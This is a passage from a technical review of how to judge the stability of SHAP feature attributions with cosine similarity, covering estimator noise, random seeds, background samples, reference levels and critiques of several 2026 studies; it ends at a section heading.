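This assumes that the error variance is inversely proportional to the budget, which can fail when the budget is small. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) analyses when a noise term of this form dominates the error. For $M$ features, it finds that a budget of order $M\log^4 M$ is enough for Kernel SHAP, under conditions that include bounded model outputs. The result doesn't specify the constant, so it can't be used to calculate a budget, but it is a reason to run the pilot with many more coalitions than features.

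### Which coalitions Kernel SHAP uses

Kernel SHAP gives a coalition of $s$ features the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With 15 features, Kernel SHAP gives a coalition of one feature about 1,700 times the weight of a coalition of seven. Kelodjou and colleagues sort the coalitions into layers. Layer 1 holds coalitions with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. Kernel SHAP enumerates a layer only if the remaining budget covers it and the layer's total weight is large enough. Otherwise, it samples coalitions at random from all the remaining layers.

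In the earlier example with 15 features, 960 evaluations remain after the first two layers. Kernel SHAP draws all 960 from the 32,526 coalitions in layers 3 to 7. ST-SHAP, the alternative from Kelodjou and colleagues, evaluates all 910 coalitions in layer 3 and draws the other 50 from layer 4, so two runs differ in at most 50 coalitions.

They tested this on eight datasets, explaining each of ten cases per dataset 20 times. When the budget exactly completed a layer, ST-SHAP selected the same features in every run. At other budgets it was still generally more stable than Kernel SHAP, and its regression fitted the model's outputs about as well. But the layers can be large. A spam dataset with 57 features needs 61,826 coalitions to complete three, and a text of 200 tokens needs 40,200 to complete two.

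Layer 1 needs only two coalitions per feature, and Kelodjou and colleagues propose it as a standalone attribution method. They compared its values with exact SHAP values for 15 combinations of dataset and model, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a method no better than giving every feature the same value. The mean $R^2$ was at least 0.94 in eight combinations. In the other seven it was 0.81 or lower, falling to 0.02 for a random forest on credit card data (based on only ten cases) and −0.07 for a support vector machine on the dry bean data. Kelodjou and colleagues describe the layer-1 values as very close to the exact ones, which overstates the agreement in these results.

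The method can go wrong when a model has a large interaction. Suppose the output is 1 if ten particular features out of 20 are present, and 0 otherwise. The exact SHAP values are 0.1 for each of the ten and 0 for the rest. Layer 1 gives the ten features 0.3 each and the ten unused features −0.2 each. These values satisfy the sum rule, but their cosine with the exact vector is 0.83. Every rerun reproduces them, so the cosine between reruns is still exactly 1.

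### Fewer evaluations than features

If the budget is smaller than the number of features, the regression has too few equations to determine the answer. Suppose three SHAP values sum to 6 and the explainer runs the model on only one further coalition, which shows that the first feature contributes 3. The vectors (3, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 3) both fit these results exactly, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. The software's tie-breaking rule determines which one the user sees. The Explanation Stability Score uses 100 evaluations per text, which is fewer than the number of tokens in a typical full-length film review.

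*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) argues that no algorithm can avoid this problem. It treats the explanation as a message and each model evaluation as a noisy transmission that carries a limited number of bits. If the message has more bits than the evaluations can carry, the chance of recovering it exactly tends to zero. The number of bits needed to specify every feature's value to a fixed precision is proportional to the number of features, so the number of evaluations must grow at least that fast.

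Finding only the few features that matter takes much less. There are about $2^{14}$ ways to choose five tokens out of 20 and $2^{31}$ ways to choose five out of 200, so identifying the five among ten times as many tokens requires little more than twice as many bits. In a simulation with 12 features, two of which mattered, Karakaya and Ercetin found that an exhaustive search over pairs identified the right two with the fewest evaluations. Ordinary regression on all 12, which resembles Kernel SHAP, needed the most.

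They also divided a photograph of an astronaut into regions and explained a simple artificial model that added up the brightness of the face. With 300 evaluations, the explanation correlated well with the truth when there were far fewer than 150 regions, but the correlation fell towards zero as the number of regions approached 300. They expect the same for tokens but leave the experiment to future work.

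But the limit depends on noise. If a model is deterministic and its features don't interact, one evaluation per feature plus the baseline output gives exact attributions. Karakaya and Ercetin treat a model's interactions as random noise, which they say gives a lower bound on how much each evaluation can reveal, but a proof of impossibility would need an upper bound. So for deterministic models, their result is better treated as a rule of thumb that a budget near or below the number of features is too small for a full attribution vector.

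### Newer estimators

Several recent methods estimate SHAP values more accurately with the same number of model evaluations. Leverage SHAP, from *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), picks coalitions according to how much each could influence the regression. In theory, the number of evaluations it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and in tests it was more accurate than the optimised Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library. *Verified SHAP* (2026) confirmed Leverage SHAP's advantage over Kernel SHAP on neural networks, using exact values for datasets where nobody could previously compute them. TreeMSR did well on some of these datasets and badly on others.

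*PolySHAP* (2026) adds interactions between features to Kernel SHAP's regression and reports lower errors than both Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP. *Adalina* (2026) shows that a modified Kernel SHAP needs a number of evaluations proportional to $M/\epsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\epsilon$, so halving the error takes four times as many evaluations.

For a cosine test, an estimate of the error may be as useful as a smaller error. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) presents a method that never draws the same coalition twice and estimates the variance of each SHAP value. Its SHAP values were about as accurate as those from shapr, an established R package. Adding up the variances gives the $M\sigma^2$ in the noise formula without a second run.

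Published errors are hard to apply to a new problem. The mean errors in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) range from less than a millionth to 190, depending on the method and the task. The effect of a given mean squared error on the cosine also depends on the length of the attribution vector. With 200 features and a mean squared error of 0.0001 per feature, the rerun cosine is about 0.93 if the squared length $\|\phi\|^2$ is 0.25, but 0.33 if it is 0.01.

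### What a fixed seed does

Setting a random seed makes the explainer draw the same coalitions every time, provided the software uses the seed. Both runs then contain the same error, so the rerun cosine is 1 however large that error is. A fixed seed helps reproduce a published result, but the resulting cosine does not measure accuracy.

A shared seed can also inflate the cosine between the attribution vectors of an input and its perturbed copy. If the model behaves similarly on both inputs, the same coalitions produce nearly the same error in both vectors, and this shared error raises the cosine. The table shows the extreme case of identical errors, for the example with 200 features, $\|\phi\|^2 = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.05$.

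| Exact cosine | Expected score, different seeds | Expected score, same seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Neither column is close to the true values, because the budget is too small. With different seeds, the researcher could at least see this problem from the rerun score. A shared seed does give a better estimate of the distance between the two vectors, because their common error cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other.

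### Background rows

In the main experiment on background size, *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* (2022), Yuan, Liu and colleagues used records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions, 3,958 of which ended in death. They trained a small neural network on 70% of the records and explained its predictions for the other 13,476 with Deep SHAP. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 background samples and repeated all the explanations with each sample.

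They summed the variance of each feature's SHAP values over the explained patients. They also ranked the features by importance and compared the rankings with BLEU, a machine translation metric that here measures how often neighbouring features appear in the same order and equals 1 for identical rankings.

| Background rows | Summed variance for age | BLEU, all features | Top quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Bottom quarter |
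|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.31 | 0.432 | 0.478 | 0.269 | 0.360 | 0.619 |
| 500 | 22.16 | 0.557 | 0.594 | 0.387 | 0.509 | 0.739 |
| 1,000 | 11.21 | 0.644 | 0.657 | 0.476 | 0.624 | 0.818 |

The figures for age, divided by the number of patients, correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.11 with 100 background rows and 0.03 with 1,000. A standard deviation of 0.11 is large for a model that outputs a probability. In theory, using ten times as many rows should cut the variance to a tenth. Across the 21 features, it fell by a factor of 5 to 23, which is roughly consistent with the theory.

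The middle of the ranking was the least stable part at every size. The score on a more lenient comparison, which checked only whether the same features fell in the same quarter of the ranking, rose from 0.868 to 0.924. Yuan and colleagues recommend using as many rows as computing resources allow, and note that the computation grows in proportion to the number of rows. They studied one dataset and one model, and they computed the variance of absolute SHAP values. A value that alternated between +0.05 and −0.05 would therefore have counted as perfectly stable, although the sign changes would lower the cosine similarity.

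The rankings combined SHAP values from all 13,476 patients but still changed from one background sample to the next. Adding patients could not average out this error, because all patients in a run shared the same background rows.

In the linear model from the previous section, background error lowers the cosine most for inputs close to the average. Suppose every feature has a weight of 1, an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With $B$ background rows, the error in each feature's estimated average has a variance of $1/B$, and this error carries over to the feature's attribution. For an applicant one standard deviation from the average on every feature, two background samples of 100 rows give vectors with a cosine of about 0.99. For an applicant only a fifth of a standard deviation away, the cosine is about 0.80, and raising it to 0.98 takes 1,000 rows. The number of features cancels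 out of this calculation, so the effect of background error, unlike that of coalition error, does not grow with the number of features.

The main comparison should still use the same background rows throughout. The researcher should also draw a second background sample and repeat the test on some of the inputs. If the scores change noticeably, the first sample was too small. Running more coalitions will not fix this, as the rerun study by Hwang and colleagues showed on the credit data.

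### Models that are random themselves

Language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so the same coalition can produce a different output each time. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) studied how this affects Shapley values. They gave GPT-4.1-mini lists of four to ten symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. Each symptom was a feature, and the value of a coalition of symptoms was the similarity between the model's answer to those symptoms alone and its answer to the full list.

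The standard calculation queried the model again each time the formula needed a coalition's value. This breaks the sum rule because the total both adds and subtracts each intermediate coalition's value, and those terms don't cancel when the model's answers differ. Storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it restores the rule and reduces the number of queries for ten symptoms from 10,240 to 1,024.

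Naudot and colleagues then used cosine similarity to compare methods that need less computation with the standard calculation. The version with stored answers agreed with the standard calculation most consistently across different numbers of symptoms. Removing one symptom at a time was the least consistent, and computing Shapley values within a sliding window of three symptoms fell in between.

The standard calculation is itself random, however, so it is an imperfect reference. If two standard runs had a cosine of 0.8 with each other, even the exact vector of average effects would score only about 0.89 against one of them. Storing answers doesn't remove this noise, because each SHAP value still depends on a single answer per coalition, and a rerun that reuses the stored answers automatically scores 1. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model seem less random than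 it is. Averaging several answers for each coalition reduces the noise but increases the number of model calls proportionally.

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) measured the effect of such randomness on rankings. Chen and Guo asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risks described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, and treated the text under each risk heading as one feature. There were few enough headings to evaluate every coalition, so the differences between runs came from the language model. They repeated the calculation 30 times and recorded how far each heading's rank was, on average, from its rank in the averaged results. These are the figures for Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report.

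| Risk heading | Mean SHAP value | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 0 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 0 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0 |

Chen and Guo conclude that the ranks are stable when the values are well separated and fluctuate slightly when the values are close. This understates the instability of the three headings with values near 1. Shuffling three items at random would give average rank shifts of 1, 0.67 and 1, almost exactly what they found, so a single run gives no information about the order of these three.

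A cosine would not have shown this, because the two largest values dominate it and they hardly moved. With the variation between single runs estimated from Chen and Guo's confidence intervals, the noise formula gives an expected cosine of about 0.99. The bank's overall rating also averaged 10, the maximum, which may have hidden some of the model's variation.

### Why pairs are not independent

As in the paraphrase test, the pairs in a group are not independent. With 200 inputs there are 19,900 pairs, and one unusual input can lower the cosines of 199 of them. Treating the pairs as independent makes the mean pairwise cosine look far more precise than it is.

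For the 90 to 10 split between opposite explanations, where the average cosine is about 0.64, the usual formula for independent observations gives a standard error of 0.005. The correct standard error is about 0.07, because the score depends only on how many of the 200 sampled inputs have each explanation, and that number varies from sample to sample. The 19,900 pairs therefore give only as precise an estimate as about 128 independent cosines would. The same caution applies to experiments that compare repeated runs. Yuan and colleagues average BLEU scores over 4,950 pairs for each background size, but these pairs come from only 100 runs.

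A bootstrap over inputs gives a more accurate interval and requires no new SHAP values. The researcher draws 200 inputs from the original 200 with replacement, computes the mean pairwise cosine of the drawn set, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these means.

Some inputs will appear more than once in a drawn set. An input has a cosine of 1 with its own copy, so the researcher must exclude these pairs. On average they make up one pair in 200 for 200 inputs, which hardly matters, but one in 20 for 20 inputs. There they would raise a score of 0.10 to about 0.145. If $u_i$ is the attribution vector of input $i$ divided by its length, and $w_i$ is the number of times the input appears among the $k$ draws, the mean without copies is

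$$C^* = \frac{\left\|\sum_i w_i u_i\right\|^2 - \sum_i w_i^2}{k^2 - \sum_i w_i^2}$$

The numerator subtracts each input's products with itself and its copies, and the denominator is the number of ordered pairs that remain. As with the identity for the mean pairwise cosine, this avoids computing the pairs one by one.

The researcher should resample the units that were sampled independently. If the data contain several attempts at each task, or several admissions of the same patient, the researcher should draw whole tasks or patients. When comparing original and paraphrased texts, the researcher should keep each text with its paraphrase and compute the difference between the two scores within each resample. The method becomes unreliable when the true average is close to 0, where the intervals tend to be too wide.

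The bootstrap accounts for coalition noise if the explainer drew coalitions separately for each input, because each vector then has its own error. It can't account for an error that all the vectors share. If they were all computed with the same background sample of 100 rows, every bootstrap resample contains the same shift, and the researcher has to recompute the explanations with new background rows to measure its effect.

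## Deciding whether a score is high

To judge whether a score is high, a researcher needs to compare it with the reference level, which is the score expected when the stability being tested for is absent, and the ceiling, which is the highest score possible given the noise in the explainer. A narrow confidence interval is not enough, because it shows only that the score is precise.

### When zero is the wrong reference

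Zero seems a natural reference because unrelated vectors are at right angles on average if their directions are random. If the axes are rotated so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector, scaled to length 1. The squares of that vector's $M$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/M$. Since the cosine averages 0, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{M}$.

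With 8 features, the cosine similarity between unrelated attribution vectors has a standard deviation of 0.35, and one pair in twenty scores above 0.58. With 200 features, one unrelated pair in twenty scores above 0.12. A single cosine of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that two explanations are related if they cover a table with few features, but strong evidence if they cover a long text.

If some features have much larger SHAP values than others, chance scores spread out further. For independent values that average zero and have standard deviations $\sigma_j$, the number of features that matters is roughly

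$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \sigma_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^4}$$

If 5 of 100 features vary ten times as much as the rest, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is about 7, so chance scores spread almost as widely as they would with only seven features.

Zero is the wrong baseline for vectors of absolute SHAP values. No product in the numerator can be negative, so the cosine can't fall below 0. If the entries are independent, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, two vectors with many features typically score about $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$, the formula used earlier for texts. This is 0.75 for entries spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, and $2/\pi$, or 0.64, for the absolute values of normally distributed entries. With only 8 entries of the latter kind, the average is 0.68. A cosine of 0.7 between vectors of absolute values may therefore reflect no agreement.

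### References a researcher can compute

The simplest practical way to get a reference is to shuffle one vector's feature labels many times, recomputing the cosine after each shuffle. This keeps the sizes and signs of the SHAP values but assigns them to features at random.

However, shuffling can give a baseline that is too low. Suppose income has a SHAP value of 0.5 for every refused applicant, while nine other features have unrelated values that average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The SHAP vectors of any two refused applicants then have a cosine of about 0.74, compared with 0.07 after shuffling. If a perturbed copy of an application also scores 0.74 against the original, its explanation is no closer to the original's than another refused applicant's would be, so 0.74 is the useful baseline here.

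Pairs from different classes are a common alternative for grouped inputs. If income has a value of −0.5 for approved applicants, the cosine between a refused and an approved applicant is about −0.74. The large gap between 0.74 and −0.74 comes from the sign of the income value, and the sum rule makes some difference of this kind likely between classes. Reference pairs should differ from the tested pairs only in the property under study. For example, to test whether one branch's refusals have similar explanations, a researcher should compare them with refusals from all branches.

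A researcher can also shuffle the training labels, train the same type of model on them and explain the same inputs. Any similarity that remains comes from the explainer, the baseline and the inputs, rather than from a real relationship with the outcome. If the model trained on shuffled labels scores 0.60 and the one trained on real labels scores 0.65, the real relationship adds little. The comparison needs several shuffled-label models, since one could be unusual. It also needs a check for sampling error, because a model trained on shuffled labels may give almost the same output for every input, leaving SHAP values so small that they are mostly error.

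The ceiling comes from reruns. As the noise calculation showed, two inputs with parallel exact vectors and rerun scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$ should score only about $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$. The position of a score between the two limits is

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{reference}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{reference}}$$

A score of 0.80 is halfway from the reference to the ceiling if the reference is 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.90. If the reference is 0.10 and the ceiling is 0.82, the same score is 97% of the way. This ratio becomes erratic when the reference and ceiling are close together, so the results should include both of them along with the score.

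### Two published scores

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, built a system that turns SHAP values into written explanations for clinicians. Its models predict whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The team compared 30 resampled attribution vectors with a fixed one and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.96, which they describe as high.

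This is a rerun test, so random directions are a very easy reference to beat. The models use at least 50 features: 18 clinical measurements, 32 coordinates derived from a medical ontology and a set of category counts. If the features vary equally, scores between random directions have a standard deviation of at most 0.14. A score of 0.96 therefore rules out an explainer that returns pure noise, but that was already expected.

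The score's distance from its maximum of 1 is more informative. Noise accounts for about 4% of a vector's average squared length if the fixed vector is as noisy as the others, and about 8% if the fixed vector is exact. That much noise seems acceptable for describing the overall pattern, but a score between different patients would show whether the vectors are precise enough to tell the patients' explanations apart.

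Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report a run-to-run stability of 0.971. They define this measure as $(1+\cos)/2$, which gives unrelated vectors 0.5 instead of 0. If the 0.971 follows that definition, the underlying cosine is 0.94. When they added a little noise to the input, the top-k Jaccard was only 0.748. For a list of ten features, that would mean one or two had changed. The two tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the researchers acknowledge that a few large features may be driving the cosine.

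Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) report the second score in *CALM*. They trained a language model to take cultural context into account. For 1,000 texts from a dataset about stereotypes, they compared the model's SHAP vectors with those from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of an input. The mean cosine was 0.672, with a standard deviation of 0.251. They tested the mean against 0, obtained p < 0.001 and called the agreement moderate.

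With 1,000 texts, the standard error is 0.008, so a mean cosine of 0.03 with the same spread would also have given p < 0.001. The test shows that the two methods are at least slightly related, which is a low standard for two explanations of the same output.

The published figures do allow a rough estimate of a better reference. Suppose that in each vector a share $q^2$ of the squared length comes from the vector's mean, and that the means have the same sign. Then

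$$\cos = q^2 + (1-q^2)\,r$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation, and the average cosine after shuffling the tokens is exactly $q^2$. Shen and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.639, which makes $q^2$ about 0.09. The real score of 0.672 is far above that, so the two methods do seem to agree on which tokens matter. This is an approximation because it applies the formula to averages over texts.

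The paper reports no rerun scores, so we can't tell whether the cosine of 0.672 between SHAP and LIME is close to the ceiling. If each method had a rerun score of 0.8, the cosine corrected for noise would be 0.84. If both were almost perfectly repeatable, the 0.672 would reflect a real difference between the methods.

Their third measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares two sets of positive weights that each add up to 1, and it is 0 when the sets are identical. Shen and colleagues found a divergence of 0.224, tested it against 1 and called it low. But 1 is a misleading reference, because the divergence would reach it only if the two methods had no token in common. Two unrelated sets of weights drawn from an exponential distribution have a divergence of about 0.19 with natural logarithms, or 0.28 with base-2 logarithms.

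### A study with explicit null models

Hwang and colleagues built reference levels into their study of SHAP reruns. They explained five types of model on four tables, usually with 100 background rows, and changed the explainer's seed and the training seed separately. Each set of five runs gave ten pairs of explanations per input, and they counted the pairs whose two explanations differed by more than a reference level.

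For Euclidean distance, the reference imagines a fixed total importance $T$ that a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for random shares of a whole, divides among $M$ features. On average, the $g$ leading features get a share $\rho$ of the total, and $\kappa$ controls how little the shares vary. For two independent draws $X$ and $Y$, Hwang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^2 = \frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{g}-\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{M-g}\right)$$

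They set $T = 0.4$ for every dataset, tried several values of $\rho$ and $\kappa$, and used the smallest resulting distance as the threshold.

For rankings, they used a Mallows model, which generates randomly altered copies of one ranking. Each pair of features swapped relative to the original multiplies a copy's probability by $q$. They tried $q$ = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and again used the smallest average difference as the threshold.

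When Euclidean distance was the reference, the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model, but it was substantial when the reference was the top three features. These results are for a neural network called FT-Transformer, with background rows drawn at random.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs above the top-3 threshold | Pairs with different leading features |
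|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Not reported |

On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed across the five runs for 67.7% of applicants. Choosing background rows that better represent the training data reduced this only to 62.0%. Using 1,600 random rows instead of 100 lowered the share of pairs with different top-three lists from 49% to 19%.

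For one German Credit applicant, for example, the model predicted a 94% probability of bad credit, but the top three features changed in all ten comparisons between the five runs. No feature made the top three in more than three runs, and the credit amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This was an extreme case, as the typical applicant in that dataset had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four runs.

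Another test used a medical dataset with 278 features, and the software kept only ten of them in each explanation. Two runs typically shared about half of their ten features, and the top feature differed in 34 to 38% of comparisons.

For ten features, the formula above gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.125. Two vectors of length 0.06 are at most 0.12 apart, so they fall below this threshold even if they point in opposite directions. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit had serious payment problems, so many explanation vectors there are probably short. The result of 0% is therefore partly due to using the same total importance for every dataset.

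The top-three threshold has the opposite problem. Replacing one of three features changes the Jaccard score by 0.5, which is above the threshold, so "above the reference" means only that the two lists don't contain the same three features, as the authors point out. In the Mallows null model, two disturbed copies have different top-three features about 57% of the time at $q$ = 0.3 and 84% at $q$ = 0.5. The observed rate of 49% is lower than both. That rate is still a serious problem for a bank that sends applicants three reasons, but it doesn't show that SHAP is less stable than the null model.

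Using K-means cluster centres as the background gives repeatable explanations, but they differ from those computed with the full background. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance from the full-data explanation was 0.026 to 0.051 with K-means and 0.006 to 0.010 with random rows. All of these averages are below the Euclidean threshold, yet 78 to 90% of the top-three lists from K-means differed from the full-data list. The result is clearest for tree models, because some of the neural networks gave different outputs in the two sets of runs.

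### How far this applies to the cosine

Hwang and colleagues did not test cosine similarity, so their 0% for Euclidean distance does not directly apply to it. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a small change to a short vector can alter it a lot. In the German Credit example, one feature had a median SHAP value of 0.004 but reached 0.084 in one run. If only this value changes and the other five features they list stay at their medians, the cosine between the original and changed vectors is about 0.78, while the Euclidean distance is 0.08, which is below their threshold.

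For longer vectors with nearly tied features, the cosine shares the weakness they found in Euclidean distance, because a tiny change can reorder the list. A simple bound shows when this can happen. Scale both vectors to length 1, and let $g$ now be the gap between the largest and second-largest absolute values in the first. To make another feature lead, the two values must together move by at least $g$, so the squared distance between the vectors is at least $g^2/2$. Since that squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos$, the leading feature cannot change if

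$$\cos > 1 - \frac{g^2}{4}$$

If the two largest scaled values are 0.60 and 0.40, a cosine above 0.99 guarantees the same leading feature. If they are 0.60 and 0.55, the cosine must exceed 0.9994. The rule also guarantees the same top-three list if $g$ is the gap between the third and fourth values. A cosine of 0.96, like the NEURON average, guarantees the leading feature only if $g$ exceeds 0.4, which is a large gap.

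If the cosine is lower, the order may have changed, but not necessarily. On Give Me Some Credit, the cosine would probably have shown more instability than the Euclidean threshold and less than the top-three lists. Computing it from saved attribution vectors would show whether this is true.

### Measures to report beside the cosine

The length ratio (the shorter vector's length divided by the longer one's) captures the difference in length that the cosine ignores, but neither measure shows whether small attributions changed sign.

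Sign agreement is the share of features with the same sign in both vectors. It gives small features the same weight as large ones, so it is sensitive to noise in values near zero, and the researcher should decide in advance how large a value must be to count. The reference value, which is the agreement expected between unrelated vectors, is 0.5 only if positive and negative values are equally common. If 90% of the values in each vector are positive, the expected agreement is 0.82.

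When people read an explanation as a short list of features, top-k Jaccard is the most direct check of its stability. It ignores the order of the features within the list and the signs and sizes of their attributions, and it counts a swap between nearly tied features as a real change. Two random top-three lists from ten features score 0.20 on average.

Rank-biased overlap uses the order as well. It averages the share of features that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, with more weight on the earlier shares. Hwang and colleagues compare complete rankings, which always overlap fully by the last position because both contain every feature. Zero is the wrong reference for this measure too, since with their settings two random rankings of ten features score 0.65 on average, and a ranking and its exact reverse score 0.51.

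Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a score for perturbed inputs called CIES, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability. They rank the features by absolute SHAP value in the original explanation and give rank $r_j$ a weight $w_j$ proportional to $1/r_j$. For an original vector $a$ and a perturbed vector $b$, the score is

$$\text{CIES} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j\,|a_j-b_j|}{\sum_j w_j\,|a_j|}\right)$$

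With several perturbed copies, the numerator is an average over them. CIES registers changes in length and sign, and it gives the leading features the most weight. With 20 features, the top five get 63.5% of the weight, so changes in small features still have little effect on the score. The score also depends on which vector is treated as the original, because both the weights and the denominator come from that vector.

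Văduva and colleagues tested CIES on customer, credit and employee data with four types of tree ensemble, adding 3% noise to the numerical inputs. For a LightGBM model of employee departures, adding synthetic examples of the rarer class to the training data lowered the score from 0.936 to 0.700. This is evidence that a change in training can affect explanations. Sampling noise in the explainer cannot account for the drop, because the study used exact TreeSHAP values.

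Their claim that rank weighting discriminates better between models is less convincing. They compared CIES with an unweighted version in 24 settings, and CIES was significantly higher in all of them. But this shows only that the two scores differ. Average CIES ranged from 0.700 to 0.973 across the settings, while the unweighted score ranged more widely, from 0.588 to 0.956.

If an explainer uses random sampling, a researcher can rerun it many times and examine each feature's values. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* describes a method that runs the explainer 50 times and scores the separation between the distributions of two features' values, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. It then finds the longest top-k list in which every pair has a separation of at least 0.9. For two normal distributions with the same spread, this requires their averages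 to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

This covers the near-ties that the cosine hides. The paper also includes an explainer that returns random values, which is a useful baseline. For random forests, the random explainer's reliable list was at least as long as SHAP's in 16% of cases on heart disease data, but in only 2% on mobile phone data. A low result can simply mean that two features are equally important.

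A signal-to-noise ratio is easier to compute from the same reruns. It is the absolute value of a feature's average SHAP value divided by the standard deviation of that feature's SHAP values across runs. Suppose the exact vector is (1, 0.1, 0.05, −0.05) and every coordinate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected cosine between two reruns is about 0.99, but the ratios are 20, 2, 1 and 1, and each of the last two features gets the wrong sign in about 16% of runs. The ratio identifies such features individually. No rerun test, including this ratio and separability, can detect an error that all the runs share.

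The table shows scores for the vector (0.60, 0.10, 0.08, −0.06, 0.04, 0.02) compared with (0.30, −0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.05). The last column gives the average score after shuffling the feature labels of one vector. Separability and signal-to-noise are missing because they require repeated runs.

| Measure | Score | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Length ratio | 0.51 | 0.51 |
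| Sign agreement | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| CIES, first vector as original | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| CIES, second vector as original | 0 | 0 |

The cosine is far above its shuffled level, while sign agreement and top-3 Jaccard are below theirs. Without the first feature, the cosine would drop from 0.93 to 0.03.

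## What a score allows one to infer about the model

A score well above its reference level shows that the attribution vectors agree. The cosine alone does not establish that the model reasons consistently, or that a model with a low score is faulty, though researchers often draw these conclusions.

### Agreement without sound reasoning

An explainer that returns the same vector for every input always scores 1, whatever the model does. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) included such an explainer in tests of their reliability index, where 1 is also the best score. They also used $R^2$ to measure how well each explainer's top-ranked features predicted the target.

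| Explainer | Reliability over time | $R^2$ from top features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Average attribution, given for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant vector | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The sum rule prevents SHAP from returning the same vector for every input unless the model's output is constant. But an explainer could satisfy the rule by rescaling one fixed vector to the correct total for each input, and the cosine would still be 1 for any two inputs whose outputs lie on the same side of the baseline.

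Even with exact SHAP values, a bad model can score higher than a good one. Suppose a fraud detector uses three features: the app version, the distance from the cardholder's home and recent password changes. It flags every payment from one version of the bank's app, because most frauds in the training data happened to come from that version. Every flagged payment has the attribution vector (0.6, 0, 0), so the mean pairwise cosine is 1. A better detector relies mainly on distance to flag stolen cards and on password changes to flag hijacked accounts. Its vectors are (0, 0.6, 0.05) for stolen cards and (0, 0.05, 0.6) for hijacked accounts, and the cosine between them is 0.17. In a large sample with equal numbers of stolen cards and hijacked accounts, the better detector scores about 0.58.

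### Does a low score reveal misaligned predictions?

Sakib and colleagues say that their Explanation Stability Score, the mean pairwise cosine for texts with the same label, can detect misaligned predictions. One fault they want to catch is "biased reliance on certain features", but the first fraud detector has this fault and gets a perfect score. In text, a shortcut word raises the score if the researcher matches tokens by vocabulary, but may lower it if the researcher matches them by position and the word appears in different places.

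The paper's evidence is the paraphrase test and a comparison with fidelity. None of the models had a known fault, so the results can't show whether low scores identify faulty models. The paper also reports neither a detection rate (the share of faulty cases that the test flags) nor a false-alarm rate (the share of sound cases that it flags).

A better test would deliberately introduce a fault into some of the models. A researcher could train 50 classifiers on reviews where the word "overall" appears in every positive text and 50 on unaltered reviews, then add the word to negative reviews to see which classifiers had learned the shortcut. The researcher would choose a threshold for the similarity score using some of the models and report the detection and false-alarm rates for the rest. The false-alarm rate matters a lot when faults are rare. If 5% of models are faulty and the test flags 80%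 of the faulty models and 20% of the others, only about 17% of flagged models are faulty.

Detecting individual misaligned predictions would require examples already known to be faulty and a score for each text, such as its average cosine with other texts of the same label. This score would still flag correct predictions made for unusual reasons. For example, in a dataset with few hijacked accounts, even a good fraud detector's explanations for those accounts would look like errors.

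Sengupta and colleagues used data with known answers, including a dataset in which two features caused the outcome and a third was noise. Mutual information, a measure of statistical association, scored 0.94 for stability under noise, although they judged its explanations causally uninformative. This experiment tests explainers, so it can't show how often faulty models would be detected.

### The case for using agreement as a proxy

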